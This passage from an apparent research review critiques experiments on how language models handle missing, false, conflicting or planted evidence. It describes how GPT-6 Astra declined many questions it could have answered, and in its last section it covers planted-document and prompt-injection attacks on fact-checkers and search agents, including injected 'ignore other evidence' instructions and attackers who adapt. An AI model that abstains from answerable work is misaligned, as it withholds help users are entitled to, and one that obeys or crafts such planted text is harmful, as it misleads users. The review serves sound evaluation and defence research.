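A more serious problem is that the rule scores a model by the model's own validity judgement. Suppose a complaint depends on a letter from the bank, and the experimenter has removed the letter. A careful model should report that the evidence is inadequate, but if it does so through a negative validity judgement, the rule counts this as a failure, while it counts a careless model's approval of the file as a success. Rahman acknowledges that the rule may conflate inadequate evidence with effects of the model, the prompt or the output format.

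The outputs also had a field recording whether the evidence was adequate, and Rahman treats its similar results as supporting evidence. But in eight of the nine comparisons between damaged and clean files, the changes in this field and their intervals match those for success to the last digit. The two fields probably record nearly the same judgement, so their agreement adds little support.

If a negative judgement were the right response to every damaged file, as it would be under a rule that expects abstention, success at the decision stage would be 85% for compressed files and 51% for clean ones, and the damage would appear to have helped. This reading is no more reliable than the original, because nobody independent checked whether the damaged files were inadequate, and a file can lose detail and still contain enough for a decision. Rahman withheld the raw prompts and responses, so outsiders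 can't use them to determine which reading is right.

The study may have found no recovery for a similar reason. It counted escalation as recovery only if it restored success, but did not test further retrieval or a human reviewer. A model that still lacks the bank's letter cannot correctly report that the file has become adequate. It could sensibly defer the case, but Rahman did not measure the quality of deferrals.

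The perfect detection rate needs a comparison with clean files, because an audit field that always read "degraded" would also score 100%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for clean files. Seventeen clean cases produced readable outputs at all three stages, and Rahman classed all of them as preserved successes and none as damage that the audit detected but the escalation failed to repair. This suggests that the audit did not flag every clean file, but a flagged file might also have counted as preserved if its escalation succeeded. Even if none of the 17 were false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 16%.

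Rahman limits the conclusions to one model configuration, one pipeline and one run, with 60 cases that do not represent any wider population. The study did not cover outdated evidence, failed searches or deliberate manipulation. Rahman also says the three conditions do not fully reproduce natural compression, omission or conflict, and that the results do not show how often such failures happen in deployed systems.

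### Taking evidence away in steps

Rahman applied each kind of damage at one strength, so the study cannot show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. In *Experiments or Outcomes?*, Mohammadi, Gaur and Ferraro (2026) varied how much evidence the models saw. They asked five models whether scientific claims were feasible, showing them none, half or all of the source paper's experiments, its outcomes, or both. They chose the halves at random and repeated each test five times. The table shows accuracy on 615 claims from Matter-of-Fact, a materials-science collection.

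| Model | Claim only | Half the experiments | All experiments | Half the outcomes | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 67% | 70% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 55% | 61% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 48% | 53% | 69% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 53% | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 55% | 57% | 68% | 66% |

All five models were less accurate with half the experiments than with no evidence, though GPT-5.1 lost only 1 point while the others lost 8 to 19. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that partial evidence can mislead a model. But the four models that lost the most also did worse with all the experiments than with none, so much of the harm seems to come from reading about experiments without their results. Going from all the experiments to half lowered each model's accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, about as much as the scores varied between runs.

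One claim in the collection was that replacing part of a superconductor with germanium raises the temperature below which the material loses its electrical resistance. A description of the experiments shows that researchers made and tested a series of samples with germanium, which may make the claim sound established. Only the outcome shows that the temperature did not rise.

The descriptions may mislead models by making them more likely to answer "feasible" whatever the claim. A second collection, Reasons, contains only feasible claims, so a model that always answers "feasible" gets every one right. Showing the models half the experiments raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Reasons from 79% to 99% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 77% to 90%. GPT-5.1 hardly changed on either collection. In the other four models, a general shift towards "feasible" would explain both the gains on Reasons and the losses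 on Matter-of-Fact, without any change in how well they weigh evidence.

The models in this experiment could not abstain. When the evidence was insufficient, they were instructed to choose the better-supported label and mention any uncertainty in the explanation. The accuracy score counted only the label, so expressing uncertainty did not affect it.

In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) gave models an explicit option to abstain. They degraded medical images over 15 steps, from the clean image at step 0 to solid black at step 14, using either random noise or blur. They tried three models, but two gave nearly constant replies in most of the tests, so the detailed analysis covers only MedGemma, a model built for medical images. It includes only cases that MedGemma had answered correctly and confidently on the clean image, so accuracy starts at 100%. The table gives the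 results for blur, and wrong answers make up the rest.

| Images | Step 4: correct / abstains | Step 7: correct / abstains | Step 10: correct / abstains | Black image: correct / abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, graded for diabetic eye disease | 93% / 5% | 7% / 84% | 0% / 98% | 0% / 100% |
| Skin lesions | 72% / 0% | 19% / 1% | 17% / 2% | 18% / 0% |
| Radiology, yes-or-no questions | 100% / 0% | 67% / 13% | 33% / 43% | 63% / 12% |

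On retinal images, MedGemma went from almost always right to almost always abstaining within three steps of degradation. On skin lesion images, it lost accuracy about as quickly but kept naming diseases, and it gave the same diagnosis for every black image. Its radiology accuracy fell, then rose again when the image went black, mainly because the model tended to answer "no" and "no" was often correct. Testing only the clean and black images would have missed the worst results.

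How smooth such a decline looks depends partly on the steps the experimenter chooses. The steps are in order but don't necessarily remove equal amounts of information, so adding more steps between 4 and 7 would make the retina curve look gentler. Averaging can also make the decline look smooth. Each answer is either right or not, so each case fails abruptly, but the average can fall gradually if different cases fail at different steps.

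MedGemma's abstentions depended on the order of the answer options. It abstained on every black retina image when the option to abstain came last, but on none when Hao and Floresca moved that option to the beginning or the middle. The order also affected answers to clean images, and after it was reversed, only 40% of the skin cases still met the standard of a correct and confident answer. Hao and Floresca conclude that such tests need to vary the order of the options, and note that artificial noise and blur may not resemble real damage to clinical images.

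A control can show whether a decline comes from losing relevant content or from damage in general. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) covered either the part of an image that a question depended on or an equally large part that it did not. Across 170 pairs, hiding the relevant part lowered accuracy by 28 points, while hiding the other part lowered it by less than 1 point. Neither Rahman nor Mohammadi and colleagues ran this kind of comparison.

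Text experiments can also use a model's own citations to decide what to remove. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that supported it. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, for a fixed number of rounds. A model that relies on its evidence should soon switch to "not enough information". The models often kept their verdict, sometimes citing a different sentence that didn't support it. The share of retained verdicts levelled off above zero.

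Deng and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy as a good sign, the reverse of Rahman's scoring. They measure the immediate reaction as 1 − *a*₁/*a*₀, where *a*₀ is accuracy before any deletion and *a*₁ is accuracy after the first. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the measure is 0.33. A higher value suggests that the model relies more on the deleted sentences, but the value would also rise if the model switched from "supported" to "refuted", which the researchers don't want.

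Verdicts that stay the same after evidence is deleted are ambiguous too. Deng and colleagues attribute them to parametric knowledge, but they also note that the annotations in common fact-checking collections mark enough evidence for a verdict, but not all of it. After a deletion, the document may still contain another sentence that proves the claim. When the researchers built a training method from the same idea, they therefore had three other models search each document for overlooked evidence before deleting anything. They report that training on both complete and stripped documents made verdicts depend more closely on the evidence.

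### Records that look complete

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) varied the kind of evidence that was missing instead of the amount. The benchmark covers records of decisions by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. After a harmful action, an investigator needs to know who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. Solozobov wrote 64 synthetic cases, one for each combination of eight types of record-keeping system and eight conditions. One condition left the record complete. Others removed the approvals, the policy or the model version, introduced conflicting identities, or left only the final action.

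The benchmark's reported results are for simple checking rules, not language models. One rule accepts a record if it contains any trace of the decision, and another if it contains a file with a valid structure. Each accepted 56 of the 64 records, 48 of them wrongly. A rule that looked for a signed log entry was wrong about 32. Two stricter rules accepted only the eight complete records. Solozobov's own scorer, which examines each required fact separately, also made no false acceptances, but it classified individual facts correctly only 56% of the time.

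Within each condition, each of the three weaker rules wrongly accepted either all eight records or none, because the eight cases are versions of the same design. The benchmark therefore provides much less independent evidence than 64 unrelated cases would. The overall rate of wrong acceptances, 48 in 64 (75%), also depends on damaging seven of every eight records. If only a tenth of an organisation's records were damaged, in the same mixture of ways, the same rule would wrongly accept about 9% of all the organisation's records. Solozobov says that the benchmark does not estimate how common such gaps are.

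A rule that rejected every record would also avoid false acceptances, so Solozobov reports how often each rule wrongly rejects a complete record. Rahman's paper does not report the counterpart of this figure, the false-alarm rate.

### Declining to answer

Tests of language models also need two figures, the share of unsupported questions answered and the share of supported questions refused. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 small and medium-sized open models to reply "unanswerable" if the supplied documents did not contain the answer. They used 300 questions with sufficient evidence and 300 without. Depending on the model, the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the unsupported questions and refused up to 29.7% of the supported ones. Qwen3-14B answered 41% of the unsupported questions and refused 27% of the supported ones, while the larger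 Qwen3-32B answered 49% and refused 12%. Neither model was better on both measures, and a test with only damaged evidence would have favoured the smaller one.

Insufficient evidence can lead to more wrong answers than no evidence. Chen and colleagues cite a result from Joren and colleagues in which the share of wrong answers rose from 10.2% without documents to 66.1% with insufficient documents. Relevant-looking text seems to make a model answer when it would otherwise have abstained. According to Pavlíček and colleagues' summary of the same work, small models abstained or made mistakes even with sufficient text, while large models tended to answer when the text was insufficient.

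In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets covering a wider range of unanswerable questions, including under-specified questions, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were not much better at abstaining. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and performance fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training focuses on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a partial explanation: reasoning models appear to detect internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers do not indicate this.

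*EarthRecord* (2026) asks AI agents about changes in land use and gives them tools for examining satellite images. The correct answer to 12 of its questions is "insufficient evidence", and each model attempted each question three times. Ten models abstained in at least 30 of these 36 runs, while Kimi K2.5 abstained in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in 5. Twelve questions are too few to rank the models precisely, but the results show that leading models no longer all fail to abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

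Some of the cautious models also declined questions they could have answered. GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of its runs on questions that required it to recognise something in an image, typically after two or three tool calls and mostly without opening an image. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, but Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. When Astra did answer recognition questions that required a map, it was right in 98% of runs, compared with 78% for GPT-6 Sol, which abstained far less often. A customer who saw only Astra's answers would overestimate how much of the work it could do.

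An instruction or training method that works for one kind of evidence problem may fail for another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes an experiment by Setiawan in which telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026), researchers trained models on versions of the same question with supporting, conflicting and irrelevant documents. The models learned to abstain when the search had found nothing useful, without a measurable loss of accuracy on supported questions. The researchers leave open whether the method would extend to partly relevant documents.

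Replies based on partly relevant documents are harder to score because a single question may need both an answer and an abstention. Suppose a customer asks when a warranty expires and whether it covers water damage, and the documents give only the date. Refusing the whole question would withhold the date, but answering all of it would mean guessing about water damage. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* therefore scores each part of a question separately, whereas the earlier tests it reviews give the whole reply one score.

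If someone asks an ambiguous question, such as what year Michael Jordan was born, a helpful system can give the birth years of both the basketball player and the professor, or ask which one the person means. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as refusing to answer definitively, which includes both replies. A test that recognised only "I don't know" would mark them as failures. Deleting a first name from a document does not reproduce this situation, because the ambiguity lies in the question and searching the documents further will not resolve it.

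### What deletion cannot imitate

A model can sometimes detect an artificial gap without understanding the evidence. Chen and colleagues give the example question "When was *Parasite*'s director born?" One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. Deleting the second leaves one passage instead of two, so a program can spot the damaged version by counting passages. In one dataset, passage count alone ranked the sufficient evidence above the insufficient evidence 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This clue is absent when a search engine returns a fixed number of results.

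Replacing the deleted passage with a related one keeps the number of passages the same but can introduce other clues. In the researchers' version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several documents, the replacement usually shared fewer important words with the question. Word overlap alone identified the intact version 94% of the time. Adding the same 20 passages to both versions reduced this to 51%, but a classifier that never saw the question still reached 74% by using other differences between the passages. A model could therefore score well on such tests and still fail to notice missing evidence in real search results.

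Deleting records also fails to imitate cases where a missing record is itself evidence. Suppose a company's software creates an approval record for every payment above €10,000. If a €50,000 payment has no record, probably nobody approved it. An experimenter who deletes the record of a properly approved payment creates an identical file, but the correct answer is still "approved", or at best "not enough information". A system that concludes "not approved" would be wrong in the experiment and usually right in practice. Training it on many such deletions could teach it to ignore missing records, which are a useful warning in practice.

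The right inference depends on why the record is absent. If the company's software never stored approvals, the lack of one is not evidence about the payment. Solozobov's benchmark partly preserves this distinction by noting whether a record-keeping system never captures a fact or the experimenter removed it. A deployed system would need information about what each source normally records, but many experiments supply only the remaining documents.

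An experimenter could write a new case about a payment that nobody approved, so the record never existed. The record's absence would be informative, as it is in real use. But the new case would differ from the original in its facts as well as its evidence, so the two would no longer form a matched pair.

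## Experiments that add contradictory, false or planted evidence

False evidence can be harder for a system to detect than missing evidence, because it leaves no gap and an answer based on it looks properly sourced. To test how systems handle it, experimenters write false, misleading or irrelevant text and supply it as evidence. The main studies differ on whether a system that repeats the false text has failed or has read its documents correctly.

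### A simulated search engine

Rousseau and colleagues replaced the search engine in their test environment, DeepStress. A search agent sends a query as usual, but a language model, Gemma 4 31B, writes the single document that comes back. For each document, the simulator first draws random labels for whether the source looks trustworthy, whether the text is relevant, and whether its claims are true. The experimenter sets the probability of each label.

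The generator writes true documents from verified evidence that accompanies the question. For false documents, it is instructed to introduce severe errors. An untrustworthy document has a sensational style and the address of a site from a public list of fake and misleading websites, though its facts can still be correct. An irrelevant document is a sound text about a different question. Each document is about 100 words long.

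The experiment covered 12 systems. Six were OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5-mini, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and the other six were set-ups built on small open models. Each system answered 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a collection of hard questions that normally take many searches. Every question was run in seven settings. One setting had only sound documents, and each of the other six set one of three properties to 50% or 0% and kept the other two at 100%. This gave 33,600 runs (12 × 400 × 7), each with up to 100 searches.

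Three people checked a sample of 50 documents without relying on the labels. Their judgements matched the intended trustworthiness 96.4% of the time and the intended factuality 85.5% of the time. Almost all the disagreements on factuality were about documents meant to be true, which were called false in 13 of 69 judgements. For documents meant to be false, 30 of 31 judgements agreed. Some of the documents meant to be true may therefore have contained errors. If so, the baseline included a few errors too, and the measured damage is slightly too small.

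### Three different falls in one average

Average correctness fell from 0.66 with sound documents to 0.57 when one property was at 50%, and to 0.30 when it was at 0%. The 0.30 figure combines three settings with very different results. The table gives the share of correct answers in each setting, calculated from the paper's breakdown by system.

| | All sound | All untrustworthy | All irrelevant | All false |
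|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 systems | 66% | 57% | 18% | 17% |
| Search-R1 | 80% | 79% | 15% | 11% |
| gpt-5-mini (medium) | 81% | 68% | 31% | 31% |
| gpt-5-mini (high) | 63% | 33% | 24% | 24% |

Search-R1, an open search agent with 7 billion parameters, answered as well from junk websites as from reputable ones and never abstained. The junk documents in this setting were factually correct, so ignoring the warning signs did not reduce its accuracy. Rousseau and colleagues still treat this as a weakness, because the warning signs were exaggerated almost to the point of caricature. Gpt-5-mini (high) responded to the warning signs by searching further. It used up its 100 searches in 63% of runs, and its number of correct answers fell by nearly half.

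On the real web, disreputable sites are presumably wrong more often than reputable ones, so distrusting them should reduce errors. The experiment cannot show by how much because it varied one fault at a time and never made a source both untrustworthy and false, which Rousseau and colleagues list as a limitation. The results support the claim that Search-R1 disregards how a source looks, but they don't show how many errors this would cause in use.

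Irrelevant and false documents lowered accuracy by about the same amount, but they made agents fail in different ways. About 30% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer when the documents were irrelevant, compared with about 42% when they were false. SpiqaDR, an open agent, abstained in 38% of runs with irrelevant documents and 15% with false ones. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, which matters to a user who can handle "I don't know" but not a wrong answer.

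When half the documents were false, the average system still answered 48% of questions correctly. This setting is easier than it sounds because the generator made up errors separately for each document. Nothing made the false documents consistent with one another, while the true ones drew on the same evidence. An agent could therefore search several times and trust whatever recurred, but that strategy would fail if ten websites copied the same false story.

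### Credit for not answering

Rousseau and colleagues' reliability-aware score is the rule, introduced earlier, that gives partial credit by evidence quality. Averaged over many runs, it comes to:

score = share correct + (1 − ρ) × share without an answer

As before, ρ is the proportion of documents that are trustworthy, multiplied by the proportion that are relevant and the proportion that are factual. The second share includes runs that used up the search budget. Badly formatted answers receive no credit.

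With only false documents, ρ = 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, so every missing answer gets full credit. Gpt-5-mini (high) was correct in 24% of these runs, abstained in 4% and ran out of searches in 64%, so it scores 0.24 + 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.92. Search-R1 was correct in 10.5% and wrong in the rest, so it scores about 0.11. As intended, the score is much higher for a system that usually gives no answer than for one that usually repeats falsehoods.

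It also gives gpt-5-mini (high) credit for running out of searches, which has little to do with the evidence. That system ran out in 32% of runs even when every document was sound. Its score rises from 0.63 with sound documents to 0.92 as the documents get worse. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that a system that never answered would score a perfect 1 on false documents. It would score 0 on sound ones, so both columns are needed to rank systems.

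The published summary scores also need caution. For gpt-5-nano (low), the paper reports an average of 0.83 across the three settings with a property at 0%, but the system gave wrong answers in 45%, 37% and 23% of runs in those settings, so under the formula its average cannot exceed 0.65. The same check reproduces the published 0.37 for Search-R1, but all six GPT set-ups come out lower than reported, and the average over the 12 systems drops from 0.60 to about 0.55. The shares of correct answers are safer to quote because they agree across the paper's tables.

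### What a model already knows

Gpt-5-mini (medium) answered 60% of HotpotQA questions correctly when every document it received was false. On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy with false documents dropped almost to zero for all systems. One possible reading is that gpt-5-mini resists misinformation on HotpotQA but not on harder questions.

A control experiment in the paper's appendix suggests a more mundane explanation. When Rousseau and colleagues removed the search tool and asked the questions with no documents, Gpt-5-mini (medium) got 66% of HotpotQA right and 2% of BrowseComp-Plus. It could answer most HotpotQA questions from its training, and the false documents lowered its score there by only a few points. On BrowseComp-Plus it depended almost entirely on the documents.

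This is why an experiment with false evidence needs a no-evidence baseline as well as a clean one. In DeepStress, a false document takes the place of a true one, so the fall from clean to false evidence has two parts:

clean − false = (clean − none) + (none − false)

When false documents replace true ones, a system's accuracy can fall both because it has lost the true documents and because the false ones mislead it. Suppose systems A and B both score 80% with sound documents. With no documents, A scores 65% and B scores 20%. With false ones, A scores 60% and B scores 15%. A's accuracy falls by 20 points and B's by 65, so A looks far more robust. But the false documents account for only five points of each drop. The drops differ because A can answer more questions from what it learned in training.

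False documents reduced Search-R1's correct answers on HotpotQA by at least a third. Without documents, it answered 32% of HotpotQA questions correctly. With only false documents, it answered 10.5% of all questions correctly. Half of the questions came from HotpotQA, so it can't have answered more than 21% of those correctly.

The baseline also helps detect lucky guesses. HotpotQA includes comparison questions, such as which of two people was born first, that have only a few possible answers. Without documents, SpiqaDR answered 57% of these correctly, compared with 11% of the questions that require following a chain of facts. Developers have to repeat the baseline for each new model because a later model may have learned the benchmark's answers during training.

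The same baseline, a model's score without documents, is needed to tell whether evidence does more harm than good. Wang and colleagues ran three models from 2024 on FaithEval, a test in which documents disagree but only one answer is correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 31% without documents and 21% with them. Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, from 26.7% to 27.3%, and Qwen2.5 72B rose from 26.4% to 38.5%.

The DeepStress appendix also examines how agents behave before they answer. When its documents were irrelevant, SpiqaDR remarked on this in nearly 80% of the sampled reasoning steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all of those on HotpotQA, but it still gave wrong answers in 52% of those runs. When Rousseau and colleagues prevented another agent, DR-Tulu, from reasoning in writing, its accuracy hardly changed, but it made fewer formatting errors and more confident mistakes. They also varied the search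 budget and found that rankings by correctness stabilized only after about 50 searches.

None of these experiments runs the agents on real search results. The paper acknowledges that its documents may be cleaner and less varied than web pages, and that returning one document per search is simpler than returning a results page that mixes good and bad sources. The experiments also exclude agents that summarise or re-rank what they find. Those steps could filter out a bad document or repeat its errors in a clearer form.

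### When the evidence changes sides

A baseline can distinguish the effect of removing true documents from the effect of adding false ones. A harder problem arises when an experimenter edits the decisive passage to support the opposite conclusion, because the correct answer is then in dispute.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models from 2024 a set of 190 claims in each of four languages: English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was an article by professional fact-checkers, from which another model had removed sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the articles with four operators. The first deleted sentences at random, and the second deleted those closest in meaning to the claim. The third, the misleading edit, changed important details in those sentences instead of deleting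 them. The fourth swapped sentences for unrelated ones in the same language. Each operator was applied to either 40% or 70% of the sentences it targeted.

Misleading edits lowered scores by far the most. On English claims, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80% with the original articles and 56% after targeted deletion at the lower severity. After misleading edits, it scored 22% at the lower severity and 16.84% at the higher. On German claims, its score fell from 71% to 24% after misleading edits at the higher severity, but by only about 4 points when unrelated sentences were added at the lower severity.

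About 82% of the claims were labelled "refuted", and for these Shah counted only that verdict as correct, both before and after the evidence was damaged. But an edited article can support a verdict that is wrong about the world, as the planted falsehood does in the Acme example. Shah told the models to base their reasoning on the documents supplied, so a model that answers "supported" after such an edit has followed its instructions but is marked wrong. If the edited article still contains a sentence that contradicts the claim, "conflicting evidence" becomes the best answer, but it is also marked wrong.

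Whether keeping the old label is fair depends on what the score is for. A newspaper measuring how often tampering would lead it to publish a false verdict should keep "refuted", because a false verdict misleads readers even if it follows from the edited articles. A developer testing the model's reasoning instead needs a label that reflects what the edited articles now support. Someone would have to read the articles to decide that, and Shah reports no such check. A breakdown of the wrong verdicts would also help, because a model that moves from "refuted" to "conflicting evidence" has detected some problem, while one that moves to "supported" has probably been misled by the edits.

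Shah's other measurement fits the idea that the models were often reading faithfully. Two stronger models graded each explanation out of 25 on how well it used the evidence given, without checking the claim against outside knowledge. On English claims, one grader's average for Llama fell only from 19 to 15.5 while accuracy fell by 63 points. Shah suggests that automatic grading underestimates the damage. But a grader that judges only the use of the supplied evidence should give a good mark to a sensible reading of a falsified article. (Three of the five criteria concerned political, cultural and linguistic bias, which would also keep the total steady.)

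The accuracy figures also don't match Shah's description of them. Shah states that they cover only the claims labelled "refuted", which number 181 in English and 109 in German, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 190. Llama's German score of 70.53%, for example, is 134 out of 190, which is more than the 109 refuted claims in German. The figures may record how often the model answered "refuted" on any claim, in which case they would reflect its tendency to give that answer as much as its accuracy.

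These results also don't support the paper's statement that losses are larger in languages with less training data. Llama scored only 25% in Greek and 18% in Romanian on undamaged articles, so its scores there could not fall much further. The gap between English and Romanian was 62 points on undamaged articles and can't have exceeded 17 points after the harsher misleading edit. Translating the claims into English raised the scores on undamaged articles to 64% for Greek and 51% for Romanian, which suggests that language was a large part of the difficulty even with intact evidence.

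### False medical evidence

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, made a similar edit but declined to call either response correct. Their dataset, MedCounterFact, starts from 203 questions about clinical trials, each asking whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. They created 809 altered items by replacing the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poisonous or illegal substance.

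Because the substitution is consistent, the trial results still support the original answer. Mo and colleagues call a match with that answer "evidence adherence" and warn that a higher rate is not necessarily better. Nine models answered each question with and without the trial reports, and "uncertain" was one of the options.

Without the reports, the models were more likely to say "uncertain" about a strange treatment. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer the trials supported, whatever the treatment was. Even when Mo and colleagues told the models to be sceptical, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by an average of less than 13 percentage points in every model. Model size and extra medical training made no consistent difference. In questions about poisons, up to 80% of responses with evidence showed no sign that the model had noticed anything odd.

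The made-up words serve as a control. A doctor has no reason to doubt a trial just because the drug's name is unfamiliar, so following the evidence is reasonable, but a bowling ball is implausible as a treatment. If the models were checking whether a treatment made sense, their answers for made-up words and bowling balls should have differed sharply, but they differed little.

The models' answers can be defended because the questions begin "Given these studies", which suggests they are about what the studies found. A careful reader could report that result while thinking the studies absurd. But few of the responses warned that the studies were odd, and a patient asking about a treatment would want that warning. Some models explained the oddity away, including one that took "SIM card" to mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

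The edits also differ from any fraud a doctor is likely to meet. Someone who fabricates a trial chooses a plausible drug and invents the results, while Mo and colleagues kept the results and made the treatment implausible. Their test shows that models often overlook an obvious warning sign. It can't show how a model would handle a fabricated trial with no such sign, where scepticism about the treatment wouldn't help and the model would have to compare the trial with others.

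### Mixtures of sources

A search usually returns several documents of mixed quality. Wang and colleagues built RAMDocs to reproduce this. It contains 500 ambiguous questions with an average of 2.2 valid answers each. Each question comes with about 5.5 documents on average, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and no false one.

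Llama 3.3 70B managed this on 32.6% of questions when it read all the documents together, and on 5.8% without documents. A response scores zero if it repeats a falsehood or gives only one of two valid answers, so low scores don't necessarily show gullibility. Without documents, models tended to name just one valid answer, which alone would explain most of the low 5.8% score.

Two smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues separate the causes better. In the first, they took 200 questions with two valid answers, each backed by one document, and added up to three false documents supporting a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 46% for a model that read all the documents together. In the second, they used no false documents but increased the support for one valid answer from one document to three. Accuracy still fell by up to 8%, because the model tended to drop the answer with less support.

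Some of the harm from false documents may therefore come from their number. When there are three false documents and only one for each valid answer, a reader who knows nothing else about the subject has little reason to reject the majority, yet the scoring requires the reader to do so. Wang and colleagues try to address this by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate, so that a lone document is still considered. This did better than reading everything together, but its accuracy also fell as the number of false documents grew.

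In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave models a picture and a passage that disagreed, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a description of a grey one. They measured which source the model followed rather than whether its answer was right. They crossed six levels of blur with six levels of text noise, in which random words replaced part of the passage, so each of the 2,765 examples appeared in 36 versions. As either source got worse, the models shifted towards the other.

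Barua and colleagues then tried to predict these choices from the model's answers when it saw only one source. Their rule is a weighted sum:

*s* = *p* + *a* × *t* + *b* × *v*

Here *s* is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the passage's answer rather than the picture's. The term *p* is the same quantity with neither source, *t* and *v* are how much the passage and the picture each change it on their own, and *a* and *b* are weights fitted for each model and dataset.

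Suppose a model has no initial preference between "grey" and "blue". Given only the passage, it favours "grey" by 9 to 1, so *t* = ln 9 = 2.20. Given only the picture, it favours "blue" by 4 to 1, so *v* = −ln 4 = −1.39. With both weights at 1, *s* is 0.81 and the model gives "grey" a probability of 69%. If the text weight is only 0.6, *s* is −0.07 and the probability is 48%, so the model very slightly favours "blue" even though the passage provides stronger evidence than the picture.

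Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on versions with at most one damaged source, then used them to predict the preferences when both were damaged. The rule accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation, depending on the model. The same weights worked almost as well when they blacked out parts of the picture and made the passage less relevant, rather than using blur and random words.

That transfer is encouraging for using one kind of artificial damage as a stand-in for another. It also partly makes up for the lack of a common unit of severity, because an experimenter can compare a blur of a certain width with the loss of a certain number of words by measuring how much each weakens the source's influence on the model. But only the weights transferred. The researchers had to measure that influence again for every new kind of damage, so applying the rule to badly scanned documents would require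 scans to measure. The rule also covers only a choice between two given answers and does not predict when a model would report the conflict or abstain.

The experiment corrects an earlier impression that such models have a "blind faith in text". With undamaged inputs, the passage provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the picture, partly because the passage stated its answer outright while the picture needed interpretation. Two of the four models gave more weight to pictures but could still follow the text. How an experimenter writes the conflicting passage can therefore determine which source appears to dominate.

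### Planted evidence and attackers who adapt

Someone who plants evidence will try to make it as convincing as possible. In *GPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study this in generative engine optimisation, the practice of writing web pages so that AI search tools find and cite them. Their benchmark contains claims about politics, entertainment, science, health, history and everyday life, each with a verdict checked by people and a set of documents collected from the web. They then increase the share of planted documents in the set while keeping the claim and the correct verdict the same.

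The attacker in this experiment may add four kinds of text: persuasive but misleading passages, documents supporting a wrong verdict the attacker has chosen, real articles with key facts altered, and instructions to ignore the model's other evidence. The fourth kind attacks the model's instructions more than the evidence, and a system could resist it while still treating every altered article as true. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measure how accuracy declines as the share of planted evidence rises, and report that several fact-checking methods had weaknesses that did not appear with clean evidence.

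They attribute any decline to the planted text, since the claim never changes. Keeping the claim fixed does rule out differences in claim difficulty, but the planted share does not show how much genuine evidence remains, because planted documents may either replace genuine ones or be added to them. If planted documents replace five of ten genuine ones, the planted share is 50% and half the genuine evidence is gone. If ten planted documents are added to the original ten, the share is also 50%, but all the genuine evidence remains. A system might succeed on the second set and fail on the first. As the share approaches 100%, these experiments raise the same question as Shah's edits, because a correct verdict then requires the system to reject everything it has been given.

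GPE gives the planted documents directly to the fact-checker, so it measures the harm they do after retrieval. A real attacker must first get a page into the search results. If a planted page appears in 10% of relevant searches and misleads the system in 40% of those, it causes errors in 4% of all relevant searches, but an experiment like GPE would report 40%. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) examines how readily search agents endorse manipulated web content. Its test, Search-GEO, exposes them to controlled manipulated results, according to Rousseau and colleagues. They also describe an attack called WARP, which alters existing pages written by ordinary users and relies on research agents to retrieve those pages repeatedly, so the experiment includes the search stage.

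All the planted text in GPE is written before the fact-checker reads any of it. This is a sensible way to compare methods, since each faces the same documents. But a real attacker, like the invoice forgers described earlier, can drop whatever fails. In the invented example below, two fact-checkers face four kinds of planted text, and each figure is the share of claims on which the text produces a wrong verdict.

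| | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Kind 4 | Average | Attacker uses the best kind | Attacker picks the best kind for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 17.5% | 40% | 40% to 70% |
| Fact-checker B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% to 80% |

A looks safer on average but is twice as vulnerable to an attacker who discovers which kind of planted document fools it most often. The last column depends on how much the claims on which each kind fools B overlap. If all four kinds fool B on the same claims, an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them, but if each kind fools it on different claims, the attacker can succeed on 80%. Researchers with a fixed set of planted documents could calculate both columns from their existing results if they recorded the result for each claim.

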